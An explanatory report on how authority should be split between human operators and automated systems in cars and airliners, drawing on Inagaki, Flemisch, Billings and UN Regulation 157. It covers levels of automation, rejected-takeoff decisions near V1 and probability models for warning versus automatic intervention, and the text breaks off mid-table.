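# How much control a human operator should have over an automated system, given training, age and fatigue

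## What does it mean to have authority over an automated system?

Human factors engineering studies how people and machines work together, including how to divide a task between an operator and an automated system. An airliner can fly much of its route on autopilot, and a car can hold its lane, keep its distance and brake. If a person stays at the controls, someone must decide beforehand whether the person or the system prevails when they disagree. The right answer may depend on the operator, because an airline pilot, a driver of 82 and a surgeon at the end of a night shift differ in what they can safely control. Some vehicles will avoid this problem by having no driver, and a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The problem remains in any vehicle where a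 person can still take the wheel.

In *Design of human–machine interactions in light of domain-dependence of human-centered automation*, the risk engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki (2006) compared how two cars would respond if the car in front slowed sharply on a motorway while the driver was drowsy. The first gives a warning and tightens the seat belts, but crashes if the driver still does nothing. The second gives the same warning, then brakes if it calculates that a collision is imminent and the driver is late to respond. It doesn't override a command, because the driver has given none, but it acts without the driver's consent. The comparison raises the question of whether the car or the driver should decide when to brake.

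Inagaki's case for the second car draws on Japanese accident records. The research institute ITARDA examined 359 head-on and rear-end collisions from 1993 to 2001 for which it had detailed data, and 37.9% of the drivers had neither braked nor steered. Another 42.6% had only braked, 5.6% had only steered and 13.9% had done both. The sample includes only crashes, so it does not measure how often drivers in general fail to react, or how many of these drivers would have responded to a warning. But drivers clearly do nothing in enough crashes that designers have to plan for it.

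### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

Arguments about who should decide often go wrong because people use "control" to mean several different things. Flemisch, Heesen and colleagues (2012) distinguished four of them in *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation*.

A human or machine has *control* when it influences a situation so that the outcome matches its goals. This normally takes a loop of perceiving, choosing an action, acting, and perceiving the result. A driver who looks down at a phone still moves the car but breaks the loop, because they can't see the result.

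*Ability* is the skill and resources needed to go round that loop. Resources include tools, other people and time. Even a skilled driver lacks the ability to avoid a crash when there is too little time to react.

*Authority* is what a person or machine is allowed to do, and the system's designers usually set it in advance. *Responsibility* is the duty to bring about an outcome and be held accountable for it afterwards.

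Flemisch and colleagues then proposed a rule for how these should fit together. If each quantity stands for a portion of the control task, the rule is

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability.

In the paper, a system is consistent when authority does not exceed ability and responsibility does not exceed authority. Someone with more authority than ability may do things that they cannot do safely. If their responsibility exceeds their authority, they take the blame for what they had no right to change. The paper's extreme case is an automated system that does all the work while its human operator keeps all the responsibility.

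Their everyday example is a parent and a young child walking hand in hand to a busy road. The child judges traffic poorly, so has less say over when to cross. The parent can judge the traffic and can carry the child out of danger. If something goes wrong, the parent is fully responsible.

The rule is a design principle that Flemisch and colleagues reached by reasoning from such examples, and no experiment supports it. It sets only upper limits on authority, so on its own it gives a reason to take authority away from a drowsy driver but no reason to give an expert the final say. A designer could give a highly skilled pilot no authority and still satisfy both inequalities. Flemisch and colleagues note that people who rate their own ability highly tend to want authority to match, but they describe this as a tendency and leave it out of the rule.

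Whether a human or a machine can handle a task depends on how much of it the other is doing. Flemisch and colleagues draw a scale from fully manual to fully automatic operation and mark the range that each can handle. In one of their illustrations, the machine needs the human to contribute at least 20% of the control. In another, set in a difficult driving environment, the human needs a good deal of help, and the workable divisions run from 40% human and 60% machine to 20% human and 80% machine. The percentages are invented, and it's not obvious how anyone would measure them on a real road, but they illustrate why "can this person drive?" is often the wrong question to ask about an automated car.

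There are two kinds of authority. The authority to control is the authority to carry out a given share of the task, and *change authority* is the right to alter the shares. HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated vehicles, built cars with three modes: one in which the driver did most of the work, one with automatic speed and distance keeping, and one in which the machine did most of the driving. In normal conditions, only the driver could switch modes, and the machine could only suggest a switch. Even when the machine was doing nearly all the driving, it had no right to decide whether to continue.

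### A rule its own proposers broke

In emergencies, however, HAVEit's designers gave the machine change authority if the driver could no longer react in time. Flemisch and colleagues note that the situation is similar when a driver falls asleep or is otherwise impaired. The machine could then switch to fully automatic operation and deal with the danger.

Under the consistency rule, the driver should have lost the right to take back control at that moment, because they could no longer exercise it. The designers left that right in place. Flemisch and colleagues acknowledge that they accepted the inconsistency because the law at the time required that drivers could always override the automation.

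Another oddity of HAVEit was that it could start handing control *to* the driver when it detected drowsiness or distraction. The paper explains this only with a brief reference to "responsibility issues". This seems backwards, because it gives more of the task to a person who has just become less fit for it. As a safeguard, the system could move to a higher level of automation if the driver failed to respond to escalating alarms.

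Under the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, "every driver shall at all times be able to control his vehicle". OICA's *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013), a proposal from the international carmakers' association, records that this requirement had raised doubts about whether modern driver assistance was compatible with the convention.

The rules now allow more for at least one kind of system. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, entered into force on 22 January 2021 (United Nations, 2020). The text from UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, allows the system to weaken or suppress a driver's input if it has detected that the input is creating an imminent risk of collision. If the drowsy driver wakes suddenly and steers towards a lorry in the next lane, the system may now resist, whereas the law that bound HAVEit required the driver's input to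 prevail. The permission is narrow, and a driver who steers somewhere harmless can still override the system, but it brings authority closer to ability than HAVEit's designers could.

### Levels of automation

The usual scale for describing how much a machine may do on its own has ten steps. The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank introduced it in 1978, and Inagaki and colleagues later added a step between the sixth and seventh.

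| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the human does everything |
| 2 | Lists all the possible actions |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one action |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the human approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the human vetoes it within a set time |
| 6.5 | Announces the action and carries it out at once |
| 7 | Acts, and always reports afterwards |
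| 8 | Acts, and reports only if the human asks |
| 9 | Acts, and selects for itself whether to report |
| 10 | Decides and does everything without regard to the human |

Inagaki draws the line after level 5. Up to that point the human keeps final authority, and from level 6 upwards the human may no longer be in command. The line belongs there because, if the operator is asleep, a level 5 system does nothing without approval, while a level 6 system goes ahead unless the operator objects.

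The added level, 6.5, makes sense for emergencies. A machine at level 6 has to wait for a possible veto, and by then it may be too late for braking to help. A machine at level 7 acts immediately but tells the operator only afterwards, which can startle them. A machine at level 6.5 also acts immediately, but it announces the action as it does so. Inagaki illustrates the difference with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set distance from the car in front. If that car brakes very hard, a level 4 design sounds an alert telling the driver to brake. A level 6 design sounds the alert and brakes if the driver has not responded within a fixed time. A level 6.5 design sounds the alert and brakes at the same time.

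However, the scale ranks machines by whether they can *start* an action without human consent and leaves out whether the human can *stop* it. HAVEit's emergency function acted without the driver's approval, which places it at level 6 or above, yet the driver could take back control. An alert driver therefore still had the last word in the ordinary sense, but a sleeping driver did not, whatever was written in the manual. Anyone who claims that a human "has final authority" over a system should say whether they mean that the human must approve its actions or can stop them.

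One machine can also have several levels of automation at once. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) follows a scheme that splits a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each with its own level. A committee of the US National Research Council used this split for air traffic control and recommended a high degree of automation for gathering and analysing information. It wanted human controllers to keep making the decisions, apart from certain decision aids.

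### Trading control, sharing it and asking for it back

A human and a machine can divide control in two ways. In *trading*, one does the whole task and then passes it to the other. Airline pilots usually manage the aircraft's vertical path themselves during take-off, may leave it to the automation in the climb, and may take it back for the descent. In *shared control*, both act on the same task at the same time, as when a lane-keeping system adds a little torque to the driver's steering.

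The boundary between sharing and trading control depends on how narrowly a task is defined. If the car manages the speed while the driver steers, Inagaki classes the two as sharing the task of driving. Someone who counted speed as a separate task could just as well say that the driver has traded it to the car. The formulas that blend two steering commands into one matter only for sharing in the strict sense, where the driver and the car both steer at the same time.

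A *takeover request* is a machine's signal that the human should resume control. A lane-keeping system issues one when it is about to reach the limit of what its sensors can handle. Under Regulation 157, which uses the term "transition demand", the system must make the signal more insistent within four seconds and normally has to wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop the car. HAVEit's system gave up control only when it detected clear signs that the driver had taken over, such as hands on the wheel together with some force on the steering or a pedal. Flemisch and colleagues explain that this precaution guards against a "control deficit", in which nobody is driving because the human believes the machine is in control while the software registers the human as driving. The opposite error, in which both try to drive, is annoying but easier to correct.

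Then there is the matter of who starts the change. With *adaptable automation* only the human alters the division of control, as with ordinary cruise control, which stays off until the driver switches it on. With *adaptive automation* the machine alters the division to suit the operator or the situation. A car that took over the steering on detecting that its driver had nodded off would be adaptive. (Usage varies, and Inagaki's chapter uses "adaptive" for both.)

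Adaptable automation fits better with human-centred automation, the aviation doctrine that the human must remain in command. It also means the operator doesn't have to watch for a computer changing the arrangement wrongly. Its weakness is that it relies on the operator's judgement when that judgement is worst. William Rouse, one of the originators of the adaptive approach, argued in 1988 that a person with enough attention to spare for instructing an aid could probably do the task without one. Harris, Hancock and Arthur found in 1993, as Inagaki reports, that people who had become fatigued while juggling several tasks were less likely to switch the automation on, even when they were supposed to use it. That was a laboratory study, so the size of the effect can't safely be applied to real cockpits or cars. But if the pattern holds there, tired operators are poor judges of when they need help.

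### Months, years and minutes

If authority should not exceed ability, it has to follow ability as it changes, and ability changes at very different speeds.

Training changes an operator's ability over months. Inagaki contrasts airline pilots, who train thoroughly and keep training, with private drivers, whose understanding of their car's automation can be incomplete or wrong. Ageing changes ability over years, while fatigue, distraction, alcohol or sudden illness can change it within hours or minutes. These short-term changes undermine any permanent division of labour based on whether the person or the machine is better at each task, because a person who outperforms the machine at the start of a shift may not do so at the end.

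A licence can account for training and ageing. The result of a test stands until the next one, which works as long as the operator's ability changes little in between. For ageing, much depends on how far apart the tests are. Fatigue changes too quickly for this to work. A surgeon may be far more tired at four in the morning than at eight the previous morning, but the certificate is the same.

A system can track an operator's condition only by measuring it in real time. Under Regulation 157, the system must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two separate signs, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls, have confirmed within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. If they haven't, the car warns the driver immediately, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must issue a takeover request. The regulation also ties the driver's authority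 to their condition, since the force and duration of steering input needed to override the system must vary with criteria that include whether the driver is attentive.

These are signs of wakefulness and attention, and a nervous beginner would show them as readily as someone who has driven for thirty years. A car that monitors its driver this closely still depends on a licensing office to have checked whether that person can drive.

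## Does a trained pilot have a stronger claim to the final say than an ordinary driver?

Settled aviation doctrine gives the pilot the final say. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, written for NASA, Billings (1991) argued that the pilot must be in command because the pilot bears the ultimate responsibility for the safety of a flight. Several other principles follow from this. To command a flight, pilots must be involved in it, and to stay involved, they must know what is happening. They must be able to monitor the automation, so it has to behave predictably. The automation should also monitor the pilot, and each should have information about what the other is trying to do. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, set out much the same principles in a 1998 training manual.

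Billings had a legal reason for this and a practical one. US regulations give the captain almost unlimited authority so that the captain can meet the responsibility that comes with the job. The practical reason is that computers fail in unpredictable ways, and so do aircraft. Someone has to notice the failure and work out what to do, and Billings thought people far better than computers at handling situations that no designer had foreseen. (That comparison was with the computers of 1991.)

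The legal reason does not favour pilots over drivers, because drivers are responsible for safety too, as Inagaki (2018) points out in *人間中心の自動化* ("Human-Centred Automation"). The Japanese transport ministry's programme for advanced safety vehicles makes the driver responsible for driving safely and gives the technology only a supporting role. If responsibility were enough to earn the final say, an 82-year-old driver would have the same claim to it as an airline captain.

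Billings's argument covers only half of the consistency rule that Flemisch and colleagues proposed. It explains why authority should be at least as great as responsibility, but it doesn't show that the person in command can use that authority well.

### Skill and time

Forms of transport differ in how skilled their operators are and in how much time operators have to respond in an emergency. Inagaki thinks both differences weaken the case for applying the aviation principle to cars.

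Unlike airline pilots, drivers face no regular training or checks. Inagaki (2018) notes that drivers are responsible for keeping up their own skill after the driving test, and that nobody requires them to take lessons when they buy a car with advanced automation. Even adaptive cruise control can confuse a driver who doesn't know how it picks the car to follow. If its sensor switches to a faster car in the next lane, the driver's car may speed up just when the driver sees the car ahead slowing and expects to slow down too.

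Other crew members and air traffic controllers also check a pilot's work, whereas a private driver may be alone. Billings credits much of aviation's tolerance of error to this monitoring. Part of what looks like the pilot's superior skill is therefore the work of the crew and controllers.

A pilot also usually has time to check whether a warning makes sense, while a driver may barely have time to brake. When an airliner's collision avoidance system advises the crew to climb or descend, the other aircraft is 15 to 35 seconds from its closest approach, and the crew should respond within five seconds. A modern terrain warning system issues a caution 40 to 60 seconds before a possible impact and a full warning 20 to 30 seconds before. A car's collision warning comes at most a few seconds before impact.

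The Japanese crash study, in which 37.9% of drivers neither braked nor steered, is consistent with this, but the figure can't show whether those drivers lacked skill, time or attention. If they lacked skill, better-trained operators would have a stronger claim to the final say, but training might not have helped much if they lacked time. Some aviation emergencies leave even less time than a car's collision warning.

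### An engine failure on take-off

If an engine fails while an airliner is accelerating down the runway, the pilot must either stop or take off with the remaining power. The pilot should stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1, and otherwise continue. The crew calculates V1 beforehand from the aircraft's weight, the runway and the conditions. It is the highest speed at which the pilot can begin stopping and still stop within the runway, and the lowest at which the aircraft can lose an engine, continue, and be 35 feet up by the end of the runway.

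The rule is simple, but according to Inagaki, pilots have only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, work out what has happened, decide whether it justifies stopping, and pull back the throttles. A burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms. The US Federal Aviation Administration studied accidents from 1959 to 1990 in which aircraft ran off the runway after a rejected take-off, and attributed 58% of them to pilots wrongly trying to stop above V1. Licensed professionals who knew the rule therefore caused most of these overruns by making this mistake, although the study covers only accidents and so doesn't show how often pilots get the decision wrong.

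Inagaki built a probability model to find out who should make the decision. The model starts from the moment an engine failure alert goes off and compares the expected losses from leaving the decision to the pilot or the computer:

expected loss = Σ P(situation, response | alert) × cost(situation, response)

The sum includes every combination of what has actually happened and what the pilot or computer then does. The alert may be true or false, and the pilot may judge it correctly, judge it wrongly, or hesitate because they can't tell. A late decision also causes harm, and how much depends on the situation.

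The answer changes with the aircraft's speed:

| Speed when the alert sounds | Who should have authority |
|---|---|
| Far below V1 | The pilot, with the computer only advising (level 4) |
| Between the two | Either, depending on the situation |
| Almost at V1, if the pilot may hesitate over whether the alert is correct | The computer (level 6 or higher) |

Inagaki concluded that designers should neither fully automate the decision to abort a takeoff nor always leave it to the pilot. A moment's doubt makes little difference at low speed, when there is plenty of runway left, but it can cause an overrun close to V1, the highest speed at which the pilot can start to abort and still stop on the runway.

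Evidence from real pilots supports the assumption that they hesitate. Harris and Khan (2018), in *Response time to reject a takeoff*, measured how quickly 16 professional pilots rejected a take-off in a flight simulator. The pilots responded faster as the aircraft's speed rose, but their response times increased sharply just before V1, when they had no time to spare. The sample is small, and the study timed individual pilots rather than whole crews, but it's hard to attribute the delay to a lack of professional training.

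Some of the difficulty comes from the alert. An "engine failure" alert calls for stopping before V1 and continuing after it, so the pilot has to work out which applies while the aircraft is accelerating. Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, found that a display reading "Go" or "Abort" worked better than the usual engine failure caution. They also warned that such advice is "time-fragile", because an "Abort" message that is right when it appears may be wrong a second later. They argued that this could affect pilots' trust in the automation and their confidence in themselves.

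In a related experiment in a twin-engine aircraft simulator, Inagaki and colleagues compared the two displays under two arrangements. The pilot always decided in one, while in the other the computer could take over and continue the take-off if it calculated that the pilot could no longer begin stopping before V1. The clearer display significantly reduced the number of overruns, but some still happened when the pilot always decided, and none happened when the computer could take over.

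Inagaki treats this as proof that the computer should be able to take over. However, the result follows partly from the design, because a computer that prevents late attempts to stop will also prevent the overruns they cause. A count of overruns would miss the opposite danger, that the computer continues the takeoff in an aircraft that can't fly, perhaps because the damage goes beyond one engine. The experiment makes a good case for giving the computer authority in an ordinary engine failure near V1, but a weaker one for anything more complicated.

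Even so, the example shows that the pilot's stronger claim depends on ability, which requires time as well as skill. The pilot is just as skilled near V1 as at the start of the runway, but for a few seconds may not have enough time to use that skill.

### A driver who has stopped paying attention

Inagaki's main evidence about cars comes from a simulation of the three braking designs described earlier. The design that waits for the driver allows two seconds for a response. Inagaki's 2006 account reports 3,000 runs, but the original paper, *Computer Simulation for the Design of Authority in the Adaptive Cruise Control* (Inagaki and Furukawa, 2004), reports 5,000 for each combination of conditions.

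The simulated driver follows another car at 100 km/h using adaptive cruise control. Each time the car in front slows gently and the system handles it, the driver has a little more reason to trust the system. Ten such events in a row lower the driver's alertness by one step. An event that alarms the driver raises it by one step, unless the driver has already stopped responding to anything. An alert driver brakes about 1.5 seconds after a warning, and a relaxed driver who trusts the system completely takes about 3 seconds. At the end of the trip, the car in front brakes much harder than the cruise control can normally match.

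The results below are for trips of 100 events in which about one event in ten was alarming.

| Design | Collisions in 5,000 runs, 80 m gap | Collisions in 5,000 runs, 50 m gap |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 1,300 | 1,478 |
| Warning, then braking after 2 seconds | 0 | 1,280 |
| Warning and immediate braking | 0 | 0 |

The result for the shorter gap, where waiting for the driver looks almost as bad as never braking, depends on a very small margin. On the paper's figures for speed and braking, a car needs a gap of about 27 metres to avoid a collision if it brakes hard as soon as it gives the warning, and about 51 metres if it waits two seconds. The simulated gap was 50 metres. The 1,280 collisions correspond exactly to the runs in which the driver had stopped responding or panicked, and by this calculation each car would have hit the one in front at little more than 10 km/h. The simulation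 counted every collision equally, so its results don't distinguish these bumps from serious crashes.

The results also depend heavily on how quickly drivers stop paying attention. When Inagaki and Furukawa assumed that a driver's alertness dropped a step after 20 events without incident rather than ten, collisions at the 50-metre gap fell from 1,478 to 19 with only a warning, and from 1,280 to 4 with delayed braking. Nobody had measured whether ten or 20 was closer to the truth.

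Some evidence suggests that people come to rely on a system that keeps working. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, describes an experiment in which 20 students drove with adaptive cruise control. For seven trials, an alert told them whenever the car ahead was braking too hard for the system to handle. On the next trial, the car ahead braked hard but no alert came, and the students were significantly slower to respond. This supports the general idea behind the simulation, though not its particular numbers.

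The simulation is good evidence that an inattentive driver sometimes needs the car to act, but not that drivers deserve less authority than pilots, because it doesn't model a lack of training. The simulated driver brakes promptly when alert and fails only after relying on the automation for a long time. Pilots also rely on automation for long periods. Amy Pritchett, a professor quoted in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace*, says that the human can't delegate responsibility for a safe outcome, but also that "human operators are poor monitors". If Pritchett is right on both points, Billings's principles require pilots to monitor automation for hours, which people do badly.

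### Pilots get it wrong too

Many accidents have involved professionals who had enough training or enough time and still failed. In 2002, two airliners collided over southern Germany although both had working collision avoidance systems. One crew descended as its system advised, but the other crew, whose system advised a climb, also descended because air traffic control had told it to. The systems had coordinated their advice but had no power to act on it, so in this case the crew's final authority removed the protection. In 2005, a large container ship hit a small fishing boat off Hokkaido after the navigator and lookout failed to respond to a collision alarm, although they had time.

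Other accidents show that the division of authority failed, but not whether the pilot or the automation should have had the final say. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, describes the crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya in 1994. The pilot accidentally commanded a go-around, in which the aircraft abandons its landing and climbs away. The pilot still wanted to land and pushed the nose down while the autopilot adjusted the tail to bring the nose up, and they worked against each other until the aircraft stalled and crashed. The pilot had made a mistake and then failed to cancel the mode correctly, which counts against trusting pilots. But an autopilot that gave way to the pilot's push might have prevented the crash, which counts in favour of giving pilots the final say.

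Pilots also differ from one another. Billings wanted designers to offer a range of automation options because aircrews' experience runs "from very little to a great deal", and thought automation should be simple enough for tired, distracted pilots of below-average ability to use in difficult conditions. Drivers vary at least as much, and they don't have the regular checks that hold pilots to a minimum level of skill. In a 2018 essay, Inagaki mentions older people who would rather not drive but have no other way to manage daily life, and argues that placing the same responsibility on every driver is a basic problem. Designers need to know what a particular person can do in the time available, so the categories "pilot" and "driver" are only a rough guide.

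### Who defines the exceptions?

Billings wrote that automation should never assume command "except in pre-defined situations". In 2006, Inagaki wrote that nobody had yet fully clarified those situations. An engine failure just before V1 is a good candidate, because designers can describe it in advance and there are only two possible responses. Another is a combat aircraft about to hit the ground while its pilot does nothing. Engineers had already built an automatic pull-up for that situation.

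However, a definition made in advance can leave something out. Billings objected to some electronic engine controllers that cut an engine to idle whenever it spun too fast, whether or not the other engines were working. This makes sense if the aircraft has another good engine, but otherwise the controller may remove the only power left, and the pilot cannot stop it.

Limits on how an airliner can fly raise the same difficulty, and the two largest manufacturers have resolved it in different ways. On modern airliners with fly-by-wire controls, the pilot's movements go to a computer, which then moves the control surfaces. The computer can therefore refuse a command that would tilt the aircraft too far or put too much load on the wings. Airbus gave the A320 limits that the pilot can't exceed with the control stick in normal operation, a *hard protection*. Boeing chose *soft protection* for the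 777, its first fly-by-wire airliner. As the aircraft approaches a limit, the controls push back harder, but a pilot who applies enough force can go past it. (Boeing's designs haven't always been so deferential, and software on the 737 MAX could push the nose down without a command from the crew.)

Billings, writing while the 777 was still in design, preferred soft limits, which let the pilot exceed the normal ones, and thought designers should need "truly compelling reasons" to remove that power. One example was a large modern airliner whose pilot had to turn abruptly at 50 degrees of bank to avoid a collision. This is a weak argument against Airbus's hard limits, because the A320 normally allows up to 67 degrees. Billings's stronger examples were several emergencies in which pilots loaded the aircraft beyond its legal limits. Nearly all of those aircraft recovered, though with damage, and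 hard limits would have prevented those manoeuvres.

Hard protections, which keep a pilot from exceeding the aircraft's limits, are a drawback when the pilot needs to exceed one, but they could have prevented some accidents in which a startled or confused pilot did so by mistake. Billings also worried that pilots who rely on the computer to protect them may become less careful about staying within safe limits, though this is difficult to settle from accident reports.

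Airbus puts more trust in a limit set by engineers who had time to think, while Boeing puts more in a pilot who can see what is happening. Pilot training can't explain this difference, because airline pilots need the same kind of licence to fly either make. A captain who moves from a 777 to an A320 is no worse at flying but can no longer force the aircraft past its bank limit.

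## When should a machine act instead of only warning?

Car designers also choose between hard and soft limits, but they have a third option, which is to have the car sound an alarm and leave the driver to deal with the danger. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, used probability theory to compare these options for a driver who fails to brake and a driver who begins an unsafe lane change.

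A car may need to brake when the driver hasn't, or to stop the driver from steering into another car. Inagaki (2008), in *Smart Collaboration between Humans and Machines Based on Mutual Understanding*, saw no serious concerns about letting a machine act when a person can't, but thought that letting it stop people from doing what they want might be controversial.

### When the driver fails to brake

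In the first case, the computer monitors the traffic. If it classifies the traffic as unsafe, for example because the car ahead is slowing sharply, it checks whether the driver is braking. If not, it either sounds a warning or applies the brakes.

The computer can be wrong about both the traffic and the driver. Inagaki and Sheridan write U when the traffic is unsafe, and "U", in quotation marks, when the computer judges it to be unsafe. S means safe, A means the driver is acting, and NA means the driver isn't. P("U"|U) is therefore the probability that the computer recognises a danger when there is one.

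If the traffic is unsafe and the driver has done nothing, the probability of preventing an accident is:

- with a warning: P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(IA|warning)
- with automatic braking: P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

Whether it warns or acts, the computer must recognise the danger and notice that the driver isn't braking. A warning works only if the driver then responds properly and in time. The probability of this response is P(IA|warning), where IA stands for "initiates action".

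Suppose the computer detects 95% of dangers and 99% of the driver's failures to brake (both figures are invented). Automatic braking then prevents 94% of the accidents. A warning prevents 92% if the driver responds properly 98% of the time, but only 56% if the driver does so 60% of the time.

In the model, that last probability represents the operator's ability, and training, ageing and fatigue can all change it. An automatic brake therefore helps some drivers much more than others, and helps the same driver more when they are tired.

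False alarms are the main argument against automatic braking. In safe traffic, the probability of a false alarm is P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA) whether the computer warns or brakes. But a false warning annoys the driver and makes the next warning less credible, while unnecessary sudden braking may cause the car behind to crash into this one.

The computer could reduce false alarms by waiting for more information, but Inagaki and Sheridan point out that this leaves the driver less time to respond to a warning. Both effects of waiting favour automatic action over a warning alone.

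### When the driver changes lanes at the wrong moment

The computer monitors the driver and, if it detects that they are about to change lanes, checks whether the next lane is clear. *A Lane Change Assistance System* (2024) describes a similar sequence, in which the car recognises the driver's intention and then checks whether the manoeuvre is safe.

If the lane isn't clear, the car can warn the driver, make the steering wheel stiffer (soft protection) or ignore the driver's steering for a while (hard protection). The probability of preventing an accident is:

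| Type of help | Probability of preventing an accident |
|---|---|
| Warning | P("A"\|A) × P("U"\|U) × P(BO\|warning) |
| Soft protection | P("A"\|A) × P("U"\|U) × P(BO\|soft protection) |
| Hard protection | P("A"\|A) × P("U"\|U) |

P("A"|A) is the probability that the computer detects a lane change when the driver is starting one. BO stands for "breaks off", so the last term in the first two rows is the probability that the driver abandons the lane change after getting a warning or feeling the wheel resist. Hard protection doesn't need the driver's agreement, so it prevents at least as many accidents as the other two.

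When the lane is clear, warnings, soft protection and hard protection are equally likely to intervene wrongly, with probability P("A"|A) × P("U"|S). The driver can ignore a false warning or push through soft protection, but hard protection prevents a safe lane change.

The computer may also wrongly predict a lane change. This is a bigger problem than misreading the brake pedal, because the computer has to infer the driver's intention early, from signs such as glances at the mirror. When the prediction is wrong, protection can be less intrusive than a warning, because a driver going straight ahead may never notice that the car has stiffened the wheel but would hear every unnecessary alarm.

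### Weighing an accident against a false alarm

These formulas don't show whether preventing more accidents is worth the extra harm from false alarms. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, had already weighed this tradeoff for a related problem, whether a human or a machine should detect failures. They compared the expected value of each choice, using each party's rates of misses and false alarms, how good or bad each outcome would be, and how common failures are.

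The rule below applies the same idea to the choice between warning and acting. It is an illustration written for this report and does not come from either paper.

Let q be the probability that an alarm is true, and r the probability that the operator responds properly to a warning. An accident costs L, a wrongful intervention costs C, and a wrongful warning costs c. If the machine's action always works, then:

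- expected loss from warning = q(1 − r)L + (1 − q)c
- expected loss from acting = (1 − q)C

The machine should act when acting has the smaller expected loss, which is when

q(1 − r)L > (1 − q)(C − c).

The left side is the expected loss from accidents that a warning would not prevent. The right side is the extra harm from acting on a false alarm instead of only warning.

Suppose L = 1000 and C − c = 50. If half of all alarms are true, the machine should act when r is below 0.95. If only one alarm in ten is true, it should act only when r is below 0.55. The table applies this to an alert operator, who responds properly 98% of the time, and a drowsy one, who does so 60% of the time.

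| Operator | Chance that the alarm is true (q) | q(1 − r)L | (1 − q)(C − c) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert (r = 0.98) | 0.5 | 10 | 25 | Warn |
| Drowsy (r = 0.6) | 0.5 | 200 | 25 | Act |
| Alert (r = 0.98) | 0.1 | 2 | 45 | Warn |
| Drowsy (r = 0.6) | 0.1 | 40 | 45 | Warn, narrowly |

The machine should take over from a drowsy operator only if its alarm is reliable enough. Under these assumptions, the alarm must have more than an 11% chance of being true, compared with more than 71% for an alert operator.

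Even good sensors can produce mostly false alarms if danger is rare. If a computer detects 99% of dangerous moments and raises a false alarm in 1% of safe ones, half of its alarms are true when one moment in 100 is dangerous, but only about 9% are when one in 1,000 is. It might therefore be right for a car with a drowsy driver to brake on a crowded road but only sound an alarm on an empty one, where danger is rarer.

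The consequences matter as much. If a lorry is following closely, braking for a false alarm could be nearly as bad as the accident it is meant to prevent. When half of all alarms are true, raising C − c to 500 lowers the threshold for r to 0.5, so the machine should only warn the drowsy driver.

### Where the assumptions can fail

Inagaki and Sheridan's finding that automatic action prevents at least as many accidents as a warning depends on their assumption that the action always works. If it works only with probability a, the left side of the rule becomes q(a − r)L. A machine whose action works 95% of the time should then never take over from an operator who responds properly 98% of the time, no matter how likely the alarm is to be correct.

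The calculation also multiplies the computer's chance of being right about the traffic by its chance of being right about the driver, which is valid only if the two kinds of error are independent. That's plausible for braking, since a radar and a pedal sensor have little in common. It's less plausible if the car uses cameras for both, because low sun could dazzle them at the same time.

The rule treats q and r as separate numbers, but false alarms may affect how the driver responds. People may stop listening to a system that is usually wrong, so r may also fall when few alarms are true. The rule could then seem to favour giving more authority to an unreliable machine, when it would be better to improve the alarm.

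The rule also needs numbers that nobody has for a particular driver at a particular moment. Inagaki and Sheridan give no values for their probabilities, and estimating r for a tired driver depends on how well sensors can detect drowsiness. A rough estimate is sometimes enough. If half of all alarms are true, the example gives the same answer for any r below 0.95, so it doesn't matter whether the driver's chance of responding is 60% or 80%. If only one in ten is true, the threshold falls to 0.55, and the drowsy driver's r of 0.6 is so close to it that a small error could change the answer.

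Inagaki and Sheridan think it is almost impossible to set one alarm threshold that satisfies all drivers, because people with different levels of skill and attitudes to risk disagree about which situations are unsafe. They may disagree, for example, about whether a gap is too small.

One solution is to fit the alarm to the driver. Itoh (2008), in *Human Monitoring-Based Driving Support*, tested an alarm that sounded when each of 20 drivers would usually brake, and compared it with a standard alarm based on stopping distance. When the car ahead braked hardest, distracted drivers crashed in 10 of 200 runs without an alarm, 3 of 200 with the fitted alarm and none with the standard one.

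Itoh nevertheless saw an advantage in the fitted alarm. The standard alarm came so early that drivers seemed to start braking when they heard it instead of when they saw danger, which puts them at risk if it fails to sound. With the fitted alarm, they braked at about the same time as with no alarm. But because the fitted alarm is based on a driver's habits, someone who always brakes too late would get a late warning.

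Giving the machine more authority may also change how drivers behave. Japanese regulators worried that drivers would stop paying attention if cars handled every emergency, and for years they accepted automatic braking only as a way to make a crash less severe. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, thought this was less of a worry with emergency braking than with adaptive cruise control. Drivers see cruise control work every day and can turn the attention it saves to something else. They rarely see emergency braking work, and it takes over for only a few seconds, so relying on it would gain them little and risk their lives. The argument is reasonable, but it's a prediction about behaviour that Inagaki doesn't test with an experiment.

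### What drivers will accept

Inagaki and Sheridan report that drivers in simulator experiments readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection against lane changes. They suggest that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but may resist when it stops them from doing what they want.

Inagaki and Itoh (2006) describe one such experiment in *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring*. Ten students aged 21 to 24 drove at about 80 km/h on a simulated motorway while doing mental arithmetic, which made them worse at anticipating the traffic. In some runs, a car cut in front and braked sharply. In others, roadworks closed their lane and they had to move over while a faster car approached in their blind spot. Each student drove under three conditions: no help, a spoken warning, and automatic action that either braked or cancelled the steering.

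| Situation | Collisions with no help | With a warning | With automatic action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in and brakes | 7 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
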